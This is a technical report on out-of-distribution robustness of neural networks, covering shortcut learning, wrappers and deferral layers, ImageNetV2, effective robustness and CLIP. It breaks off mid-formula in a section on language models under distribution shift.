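# Out-of-distribution robustness of large neural networks, and why layers around a model do not supply it

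## Distribution shift, robustness, and what a layer around a model can do

Out-of-distribution robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps its accuracy on inputs that differ from its training data. This report covers neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using examples. Developers collect those examples at particular times and places, with particular cameras or from particular websites, and users then give the model inputs from elsewhere. The difference between the two bodies of data is called distribution shift, and an input of a kind that was rare or absent in training is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Accuracy usually falls on such inputs, often without any sign in the output. For example, a classifier labels a photograph unlike anything in its training set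 in the same form as a familiar one, and sometimes with the same numerical confidence.

Engineers can respond to distribution shift by changing the model, with more data or a different training method, or by leaving it alone and building something around it, such as a filter on its outputs, a monitor that hands hard cases to a person, or a simpler program that takes over. Building around the model is attractive because it needs no retraining and often no access to the model's internals. It also causes confusion, because people use the word "robust" for both the model and the whole system, and one can be robust when the other is not. We can use some notation to distinguish them.

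### What training promises

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training procedure adjusts the weights until the average loss over the training examples is small. If those examples are independent draws from a probability distribution P over pairs of an input x and its correct answer y, the average estimates a quantity called the risk of the model f on P:

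R_P(f) = average of loss(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from P

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the error rate. Developers check it on a test set, a batch of examples from P that they kept out of training, to make sure that the model has not simply memorised its examples. Suppose now that users' inputs come from another distribution, Q. The quantity that matters to them is R_Q(f), the same average taken over Q, and the robustness gap is the difference:

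robustness gap = R_Q(f) − R_P(f)

A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate, since one that errs on 40% of inputs under both distributions has a gap of zero. The gap measures only how much the risk changes when the distribution changes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes R_Q(f) as R_P(f) plus this gap, and observes that classical theory bounds the difference between the average loss on the training sample and R_P(f). Those bounds do not cover the gap between R_P(f) and R_Q(f).

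It has to lie outside them unless somebody adds an assumption, and Zhao gives a short proof. Let A be a set of inputs that occur under Q but never under P, such as night-time photographs for a model trained only on daytime ones. Suppose there are two possible labels, and two worlds in which the correct labels are the same for every input outside A and opposite for every input in A. Training data from P look identical in the two worlds, so any procedure that learns only from those data produces the same model in both. For each input in A, that model is wrong in one of the two worlds. If A makes up 20% of Q, the model's errors on A across the two worlds add up to 20% of Q, so in at least one world it errs on 10% or more of inputs from Q. More data from P or a better algorithm would not help.

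A model may well carry over what it has learned from daytime photographs to real night-time ones, since both show the same kinds of objects. The proof is consistent with this, but it shows that any such success depends on a link between P and Q that data from P alone cannot confirm.

### Three kinds of shift

A mail filter that separates spam from legitimate messages can meet each of the standard kinds of shift.

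In covariate shift, the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a company trains a spam filter on the mail of office staff and then gives it to students, whose messages are shorter and full of slang and links. The definition of spam hasn't changed, but the filter now handles kinds of messages that contributed little to its training loss.

In label shift, how common each class is changes, but the examples within each class look the same as before. Suppose a spam filter misses 10% of spam and wrongly stops 1% of legitimate mail. When spam makes up 10% of all messages, the filter errs on 1.9% of them. If a leaked address list raises spam to 60% of messages, the overall error rate rises to 6.4%, even though the filter's error rates on spam and on legitimate mail haven't changed.

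In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. For example, notices about a parcel held at customs may have been mostly genuine when the company gathered its training data. Once fraudsters copy the wording, most messages with that text are spam, and a filter that learned the old relation perfectly will still classify them as genuine.

Zhao also lists shifts in the mix of subgroups and in background conditions or instructions, and warns against naming a shift without checking the assumption behind the name. Calling a shift "covariate shift" assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, and calling it "label shift" assumes that each class keeps its usual appearance. A method built on either assumption works only if that assumption is true. In practice, shifts are often mixtures. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model may have different scanners, a different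 disease rate and different diagnostic habits, all at once.

### How a network learns a rule that fails elsewhere

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cows and camels, with equal numbers of each. In 95% of the photographs from P, the background matches the animal, with grass behind cows and sand behind camels. The animal's shape is also a cue, but distance and odd poses make it correct only 92% of the time. If the two cues fail independently, combining them does not improve accuracy, because when they disagree the background is more likely to be right than the shape. The best available rule on P is therefore to use the background and ignore the shape, and a training procedure that perfectly minimizes error on P will learn that rule.

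Now let Q contain more cows on beaches and camels in grassy paddocks, so that the background matches only 70% of the time. The background rule errs on 30% of Q. The shape rule still errs on 8%. The network that won on P has a robustness gap of 25 percentage points, and the one that lost has no gap at all. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general.)

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this pattern its current name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. To demonstrate one, they trained a small three-layer network on images showing either a star or a moon. Stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new images with the same placement. When the researchers moved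 the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape.

At least three rules fit those training images: one by shape, one by location and one by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All of them give the right answers on further test images from the same distribution, so telling them apart requires images in which the cues give different answers. The network's design also affects which rules it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

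Their review also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could predict reasonably well while using little information about pneumonia itself. This shortcut would have improved its score on a test set from the original hospitals.

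Larger datasets have not solved the problem. Models that answer questions about images have a common fault: they name objects that are not in the picture. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces this partly to objects and backgrounds that repeatedly appear together in the training data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) audited 194 models that link images with text and concluded that scale alone is not enough to reduce bias.

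*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports simulated tests of a robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In training, each group of tasks was paired with a particular camera view. When the experimenters swapped the views, the unmodified model never completed the instructed task. It frequently carried out the task paired with that view in training, scoring 0.73 on the experimenters' measure of this behaviour. This shows that a learned shortcut can completely override an explicit instruction, but the experimenters built the correlation into the data on purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how common such shortcuts are in ordinary robot training.

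### Wrappers and governance layers

A wrapper is any component that engineers place around a model f without changing its weights. In its basic form, it is a function w of the input and the model's output, so the system returns w(x, f(x)) instead of f(x). Other wrappers, called scaffolds, give the model information, tools or extra computation. For example, a scaffold may fetch documents for the model, connect it to a calculator, or run it several times on one question. A scaffold can improve the final answer a good deal, but it does not change f.

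A governance layer is a wrapper that controls what happens to the model's outputs or actions. It can do four things with an output:

- pass it on unchanged
- block it
- replace it, with a safe default or the answer of a simpler program
- escalate the case to a person or some other authority

Published lists differ slightly. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which covers AI agents (models that act through software tools), lists allowing, denying, delaying, escalating and reshaping actions. Delaying is a temporary block, and reshaping is a partial replacement.

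Commercial products already offer blocking. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes output filters that sit between a model and its users and stop or modify content that violates a written policy. On Google's Vertex AI platform, for instance, customers choose among five blocking thresholds for each of four categories of harm. Escalation needs more machinery, because the system has to hold the case while it waits for a decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that sends the decision to a higher authority, which may be a human, an agent with more permissions or an external workflow. The agent stays suspended until an answer arrives.

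Layers of this kind can be independent of the model inside them. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) presents AgentRunner, a framework for agents in business software, and describes it as distinctive in that its governance guarantees stay the same whichever language model the operator installs. This is convenient for an operator who wants to switch to a cheaper model. The guarantees cover the checks that the layer itself performs, such as validating each tool call. If they hold for every model, good or bad, they cannot promise how accurate any particular model will be on unfamiliar inputs.

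*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) represents a system that hands some cases to a person as a triplet (f, g, h), where f is the model, h is the human expert and g is a gate that equals 0 or 1 for each input. The system uses the model's prediction when g(x) = 0 and the expert's when g(x) = 1. The gate is often a detector, a component that scores how unfamiliar or unreliable an input is and flags inputs that score beyond a threshold. The fallback is whatever the system does instead of using the model's output, such as stopping, asking a person or running a simpler program.

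### The error of the whole system

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system uses the model's own output. Every input goes either to the model or to the fallback, so the error rates combine as a weighted average:

system error = coverage × error among accepted outputs + (1 − coverage) × error of the fallback

The fallback's error here is its error on the inputs that reach it, which are usually the hard ones. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) uses the same split in its training objective, which adds the model's loss on the cases it decides to the outside decision-maker's loss on the cases the model passes along.

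The earlier network that classifies animals by background has an error rate of 5% on P and 30% on Q. Suppose we put a detector in front of its outputs, and a person who is always right labels whatever the detector flags. The counts below, again invented, are for 1,000 photographs from each distribution.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 50 | 300 |
| Inputs the detector flags | 100 | 250 |
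| Model's errors among flagged inputs | 40 | 150 |
| Model's errors among accepted inputs | 10 | 150 |
| Coverage | 90% | 75% |
| Error among accepted outputs | 1.1% | 20% |
| System error | 1% | 15% |

The system error is 0.90 × 10/900 + 0.10 × 0 = 1% on P and 0.75 × 150/750 + 0.25 × 0 = 15% on Q. The person also has to label 250 photographs on Q, compared with 100 on P. The model's own error is 5% on P and 30% on Q, with or without the detector.

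The detector is still useful on Q, where it catches 150 errors, compared with 40 on P. But it catches a smaller share of the errors, 50% instead of 80%, and its false alarms rise from 60 to 100. An engineer who measured the detector on P and assumed it would still catch 80% of errors on Q would predict a system error of 6% there, but the actual figure is 15%.

The comparison between model and system also depends on whether we measure the increase in error in absolute or relative terms. From P to Q, the model's error rises by 25 points and the system's by 14, so the wrapper seems to prevent almost half of the absolute increase. But the model's error grows sixfold and the system's fifteenfold, so someone who relied on the system's 1% error rate on P would be further off, proportionally, than someone who relied on the model's.

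*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) uses the same bookkeeping for what it calls a safety wrapper. The wrapper, SPROUT, computes several measures of uncertainty from a classifier's inputs and outputs and withholds any prediction that they indicate may be wrong. When a withheld prediction is wrong, the rest of the system receives a missing label, which it can detect and handle, instead of a wrong label that it would have accepted as correct. Zoppi and colleagues state that the wrapped classifier is never more accurate than the bare one, because some of the withheld predictions were right. In the example on P, the classifier delivers 890 correct labels with the wrapper and 950 without it, and the rest of the improvement comes from the person.

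WeRequired a generous assumption above, that the person is always correct. By the identity, the wrapper lowers the system's error only if the fallback errs less often on the flagged inputs than the model would have. The model is wrong on 40% of the flagged photographs from P and 60% of those from Q. If a tired reviewer gets half of the flagged photographs wrong, the system's error on P is 6%, which is worse than the model alone. On Q it is 27.5%, slightly better than the model's 30%.

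Madras and colleagues make the same point with a skin-cancer model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If a doctor is even less accurate on those cases, the system does better to keep the model's uncertain answer than to pass them to the doctor. They propose training the model to account for the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. This changes the weights, so the result is no longer a wrapper around a fixed model, but they also describe a version that only sets thresholds on an existing model's outputs. If the fallback is another neural network, it may also fail on the same inputs as the first.

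### The claim under test

By definition, a wrapper does not make the model more robust. R_P(f) and R_Q(f) depend only on f and the two distributions, and a wrapper changes none of these, so it cannot change the robustness gap.

Whether a wrapper keeps the system safe under shift is an empirical question that can be answered only for a particular model, shift and fallback. The test is whether the system's error on Q stays below a limit fixed in advance, while coverage stays high enough for the system to be useful and the fallback can handle the cases it receives. Without the coverage requirement, a system could pass by abstaining on all the shifted inputs. Zhao gives the example of a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It may be very accurate on the images it accepts, but it doesn't help the hospital with the new scanner.

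*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision systems built on language models, has a formal target of this type. As the data shift from one distribution to the next, the error rate among answered inputs should stay below a chosen level with high probability, with coverage as high as possible. Besides abstaining, the method can update the model when labelled examples from the new conditions arrive, provided that the update improves accuracy there without reducing it on earlier data.

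Measuring a layer on Q is safer than extrapolating from its results on P. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on models that may decline to answer, compares such models with an ideal that ranks inputs perfectly from easy to hard. The tests include small photographs with artificial corruption at five levels of severity and tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The stronger the shift, the further the models fell below the ideal, because abstention no longer separated the easy inputs from the hard ones. This result applies to layers that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. A check that doesn't use such estimates, like a hard limit on a vehicle's speed, need not weaken in the same way, which is one reason to examine layers case by case.

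The distinction matters in European Union law because the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Under the amended timetable on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when anomalies appear or the system leaves set boundaries. A developer can add such a plan without changing R_Q(f).

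## Image classifiers on rebuilt test sets, and what CLIP changed

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers have used for over a decade to train and compare image classifiers. Its standard training set has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, such as "payphone" and "rocking chair". The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's top-ranked class is correct. By 2018 the best models scored about 83%. Researchers had measured nearly all progress on ImageNet with one fixed set of test images, so it was unclear how well the models would classify new photographs of the same kind.

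In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set. They collected images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site ImageNet's creators had used, following the documented search procedure and keeping to uploads from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then looked at grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is called its selection frequency. The researchers included some of the old test images in the grids to get selection frequencies for them too. For each class they drew ten new images whose frequencies matched those of the old ones, and they removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting set of 10,000 images is now known as ImageNetV2.

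Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152, a widely used network with 152 layers, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, a robustness gap of 11.3 points. The best model fell from 83% to 72%. When any of its five best guesses counted as correct, it lost about as much accuracy as the field had gained in five years. The team also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. People labelled the new CIFAR-10 images that models most often got wrong about as accurately as they labelled the old ones.

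### Why overfitting to the old test set does not explain the fall

Researchers had been choosing model designs partly by their scores on the old test images. Years of such choices could favour designs that happen to suit those particular photographs, in which case the old scores were inflated. Recht and colleagues separated this possibility from two others by splitting the drop into three terms:

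drop = adaptation to the old test images + difference between the two distributions + sampling error in the new test set

Sampling error is small, since 10,000 images pin down a model's accuracy to within about one point. The other terms cannot be separated for a single model, but they have different effects across many models. Later designs came after more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if tuning had inflated their scores, their advantage over earlier designs would have shrunk on the new images. Instead, it grew slightly. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, overfitting could still fit this pattern if it accounted for the same drop in accuracy in every model.

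That leaves a difference between the two sets of photographs as the most likely cause, and another experiment showed how small such a difference can be. The team assembled two more test sets with higher selection frequencies from the same pool of Flickr images.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
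| Images that at least 70% of workers picked | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Images that workers picked most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (the 2012 network that started this line of models) and a few models tuned to match it. But selection frequency can't fully explain the differences in accuracy between test sets. The original test images averaged 0.71, so by this measure ImageNetV2 should have been slightly easier than the original. Either the measure is too noisy to match two sets of photographs, or the sets differ in a way nobody has managed to describe.

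### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs against its accuracy on the old ones, the points fell close to a straight line:

accuracy on new = 1.11 × accuracy on old − 20.2

Classical theory does not predict this pattern. It limits how much a model's accuracy can differ between P and Q according to the distance between the two distributions, so the points could scatter anywhere within a wide band. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how far the pattern extends, using more than 3,000 trained models that ranged from neural networks to older methods such as random forests. On a rescaled axis, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy among 219 models. It accounted for 98.4% in a satellite-image task where Q came from later years and each model was scored on the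 region of the world where it was least accurate. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images only moved it along the line.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty t, every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on that set is

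accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in s. The same holds for any other test set, with its own μ and σ, so the rescaled accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers the line. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It relies on the assumption that one number describes a classifier's skill on both test sets.

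This correlation does not hold for every shift. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of tissue from several hospitals and tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation, so that models with higher accuracy on P are less accurate on Q. A developer therefore can't assume that a better score on familiar data will carry over to an untested kind of shift.

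### Effective robustness, and what robustness training achieved

Where the line does hold, it changes what counts as evidence of robustness. A new training method may raise accuracy on Q only because it raises accuracy on P, as a bigger network would. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed to measure how far a model sits above the line:

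effective robustness = accuracy on Q − β(accuracy on P)

Here β is the line fitted to standard models, so β(x) is the accuracy on Q expected of a model with accuracy x on P. For ResNet-152, the fit from Recht and colleagues gives β(78.3) = 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. The network scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, or practically none. It beats AlexNet on ImageNetV2 by 23 points, which is no more than we would expect from its higher score on the old test set.

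Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Developers had tried to make 86 of the models more robust, for example by training them on distorted or restyled images, or on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations computed to cause errors. Many of these methods worked well against artificial distortions, but they mostly helped little or not at all on natural shifts, where the photographs are unmodified. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

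One exception was a test that compares nearly identical video frames, on which adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the training lowered their general accuracy so much that, in a comparison of ResNet-50 networks, they were still 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the standard version. Another exception was ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, on which one adversarially trained model improved in both effective robustness and accuracy. Robustness training can therefore help on real images, but its benefits did not extend to rebuilt test sets like ImageNetV2.

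Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. One network trained on 300 million additional images dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a drop of 8.6. Another network trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness.

### How much of the gap CLIP closed

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, did much better. OpenAI trained two networks together on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training adjusts both so that an image and its own caption get similar lists, while mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a payphone", and picks the class whose phrase has the list most similar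 to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, tested it on seven natural shifts and found that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. We can calculate effective robustness for one of the smaller versions, ViT-B/32, from scores listed by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

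| Model | Old ImageNet test set | ImageNetV2 | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 1.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 0.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 56.0% | 50.2% | 5.8 |

CLIP's accuracy drops by 7.4 points, while the line predicts a drop of 13.2. The true advantage may be a little smaller than 5.8 points, because AlexNet's position suggests that a straight line in plain percentages slightly underestimates accuracy at this end of the range. ResNet-152 is still more accurate on both test sets, but CLIP is more robust in the sense that it loses less accuracy.

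Most of this advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues adapted the largest CLIP model to ImageNet. They kept its image network fixed and fitted a simple classifier on top, using ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which is close to the original, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

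This result also affects how to interpret the 75%. The old test set is a sample from P for ResNet-152, but for zero-shot CLIP, P is a large body of web images, and the old test set is another set of photographs that may differ from it. CLIP's small drop between the two test sets is therefore not a robustness gap in the strict sense. Part of the improvement arises because CLIP never had the extra accuracy that standard models gain from training on ImageNet and lose on other datasets.

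CLIP could still fail on simple images that were rare on the web. On MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, it scored 88%, worse than a basic statistical classifier applied to the raw pixels. The developers searched its training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning and instead depends on a large and varied dataset making all inputs familiar, which they call "a naive assumption". *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed the gains on natural shifts, but found that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models in its other tests.

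### Training data, language or loss

CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause of its success was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the role of language by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. One model was trained on these images with their text, as CLIP was, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, far less than OpenAI's CLIP. Even starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

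Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping a varied dataset but removing most of the language. They used 15 million captioned Flickr images, on which CLIP-style training does produce effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then taught it classes using the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

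The contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together, gave little or no robustness to models trained only on ImageNet. The quantity of data was also an unlikely cause, because Taori et al. and Miller et al. had found that training on random subsets of a dataset moves a model along the line. The remaining explanation was the training distribution. Language contributed indirectly, since captions let developers use varied web images without paying anyone to label them.

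The same paper also tests a wrapper, the phrases that describe the classes, which can be rewritten without retraining. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of templates and class names, and the choice substantially affected accuracy. Some combinations also raised effective robustness, but only by making the model worse overall. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guessing loses no accuracy under shift and so narrows the model's accuracy gap. This is a reason to read effective robustness alongside accuracy.

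Better class names can still help a system. Some test sets in the study by Radford and colleagues have a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so a standard ImageNet model has to use its classes for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver instead. CLIP's users can write "person". Using each test set's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on the few sets whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. The gain came from the change in class names, since the image network did not change.

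### Generalisation or familiarity

If CLIP's training distribution explains its robustness, it could do so in two ways. A network trained on varied images might learn features that also work on kinds of image it was not trained on. Or CLIP's web data might already include the kinds of image in the test sets, so that a test set of sketches is out-of-distribution for an ImageNet model but not for CLIP.

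In a 2023 paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second possibility using LAION, a public collection of web images and captions that other researchers had used to reproduce CLIP. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that had a close match in its training data. They then removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was, about 8.3 million of 201 million images, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A standard ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%.

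The result was weaker evidence for generalisation than it seemed, because the deletion had left many other sketches and paintings in the data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs and kept those of other animals. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 study, labelled thousands of LAION images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases. They used these images to train a classifier to sort the whole collection, and found that at least 6.4% of the images in the 2023 study's strictest dataset, over 11 million, were renditions.

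They then built a training set of 57 million images that the classifier confidently identified as natural, and compared it with a random LAION sample of the same size.

| CLIP's training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

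Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The ratio between accuracy with and without them was similar at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone did not close the gap. The 2024 paper describes itself as a direct challenge to the earlier one and concludes that web-scale training creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation.

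The measurements themselves are compatible, and together they suggest that CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without having trained on similar sketches of dogs, as long as its training data contained plenty of other sketches. This is generalisation, since the network combines a known style with a known object, but it is much less than handling a new style. Photographs also helped somewhat, as models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

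For shifts between kinds of photograph, the 2024 study is more consistent with the optimistic view. CLIP trained only on natural photographs had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them) as CLIP trained on the full mixture. However, nobody removed pictures with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds, such as chairs lying on their sides, from the 57 million photographs, so familiarity could explain this success too. An experiment to rule that out would need a way to find every such picture in the data.

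For sketches and paintings, the evidence mostly supports familiarity as the explanation. Broad training data is still useful, because the model errs less often on familiar inputs. In the terms of Zhao's proof, broad data shrinks the set of inputs that occur in use but never in training. It guarantees nothing about the inputs that remain in that set, as the MNIST digits showed.

### Measurements from 2026

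Newer vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are harder to test in this way. Most of their developers do not publish the training data, so outside researchers cannot check which images are unfamiliar to a model. The models also have no fixed list of classes, so researchers cannot pick a class that is missing from it. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, therefore redefine an out-of-distribution object as one that is in the picture but has little to do with the main scene, or one that appears in an unusual form.

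To find such objects, Lin and colleagues used several models of CLIP's general type to score how well each image matches each label. A correct label with an unexpectedly low score or rank became a candidate. Candidates flagged by every model went into a hard group, and those flagged by only some went into a simple group. People then checked the candidates. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 18,000 of them hard, and a series of questions that progress from recognising objects to counting and reasoning. Lin and colleagues tested ten leading models and report notably lower accuracy than on ordinary images, even though the object categories are common.

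Some of this loss of accuracy comes from how the items were selected rather than from distribution shift. They are in the benchmark because CLIP-like models scored them badly, and other models that learned from similar web data may well share the weakness. ImageNet-A has the same property. Taori and colleagues found that networks only a little better than the one used to select its images gained at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet. However, Lin and colleagues report that their items have negligible overlap in meaning with the training data of open models, and that closed models show the same pattern of losses. Their results are good evidence that current models still overlook common objects in unexpected places or forms, but they do not give a robustness gap comparable with the 11 points of 2019.

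In biology, the gaps can be much larger than on ImageNetV2. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a *PLOS Biology* Perspective article with no new experiments, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) cite a network trained on over 3 million images from automatic wildlife cameras in 18 US studies. Its accuracy was about 97% on data like its training data, but as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region. Training on millions of images from many sites was therefore not enough to keep the network accurate at new ones. The example dates from 2020, so it does not show how the newest models would perform.

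O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that benchmark scores can be unrelated, or even inversely related, to true error rates in use. This seems at odds with accuracy on the line, especially since Miller and colleagues found a linear trend for wildlife cameras too, but the line mainly helps to rank models. The best model on the benchmark may also be the best at a new camera site and still misidentify most of the animals there. Locating the line requires labelled images from Q, and a park that has just installed its cameras has none.

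The authors ask researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also recommend the preview tools on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face, which let users try a model on their own labelled data before adopting it. A wildlife team, for example, could label only 400 randomly chosen photographs and estimate a model's accuracy at its own cameras to within about five points. The estimate would apply to those cameras in that season, so the team would have to label more photographs after moving the cameras or when the first snow fell.

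## Language models on unfamiliar users, numbers and games

It is hard to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution for language models, as it is for the newer vision-language models, because developers train them on text from much of the public internet and seldom publish it. Access to all of the training text would not settle the question. Two messages can share a topic but differ in purpose, tone or language, and nobody knows the probability distribution that human writing comes from, so every measure of the distance between two bodies of text is a proxy.

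Part of the difference may not be in the text at all. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide a shift into a part that a language model can observe and a part that it cannot, such as who wrote a text or who labelled it. For example, suppose a company trains a model to judge customer satisfaction from American reviews and then uses it on British ones. "Quite good" is warm praise from many Americans and faint praise from many Britons, so identical reviews can need different labels. The usual correction, importance weighting, gives a labelled training example more weight if texts like it are common in the new data:

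estimated loss on Q = average over P of [Q(x) / P(x)] × loss(f(x), y)

Identical texts get identical weights, so the correction misses the difference between the two countries. The three researchers add a margin for what the text leaves out:

worst-case loss on Q = corrected estimate + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

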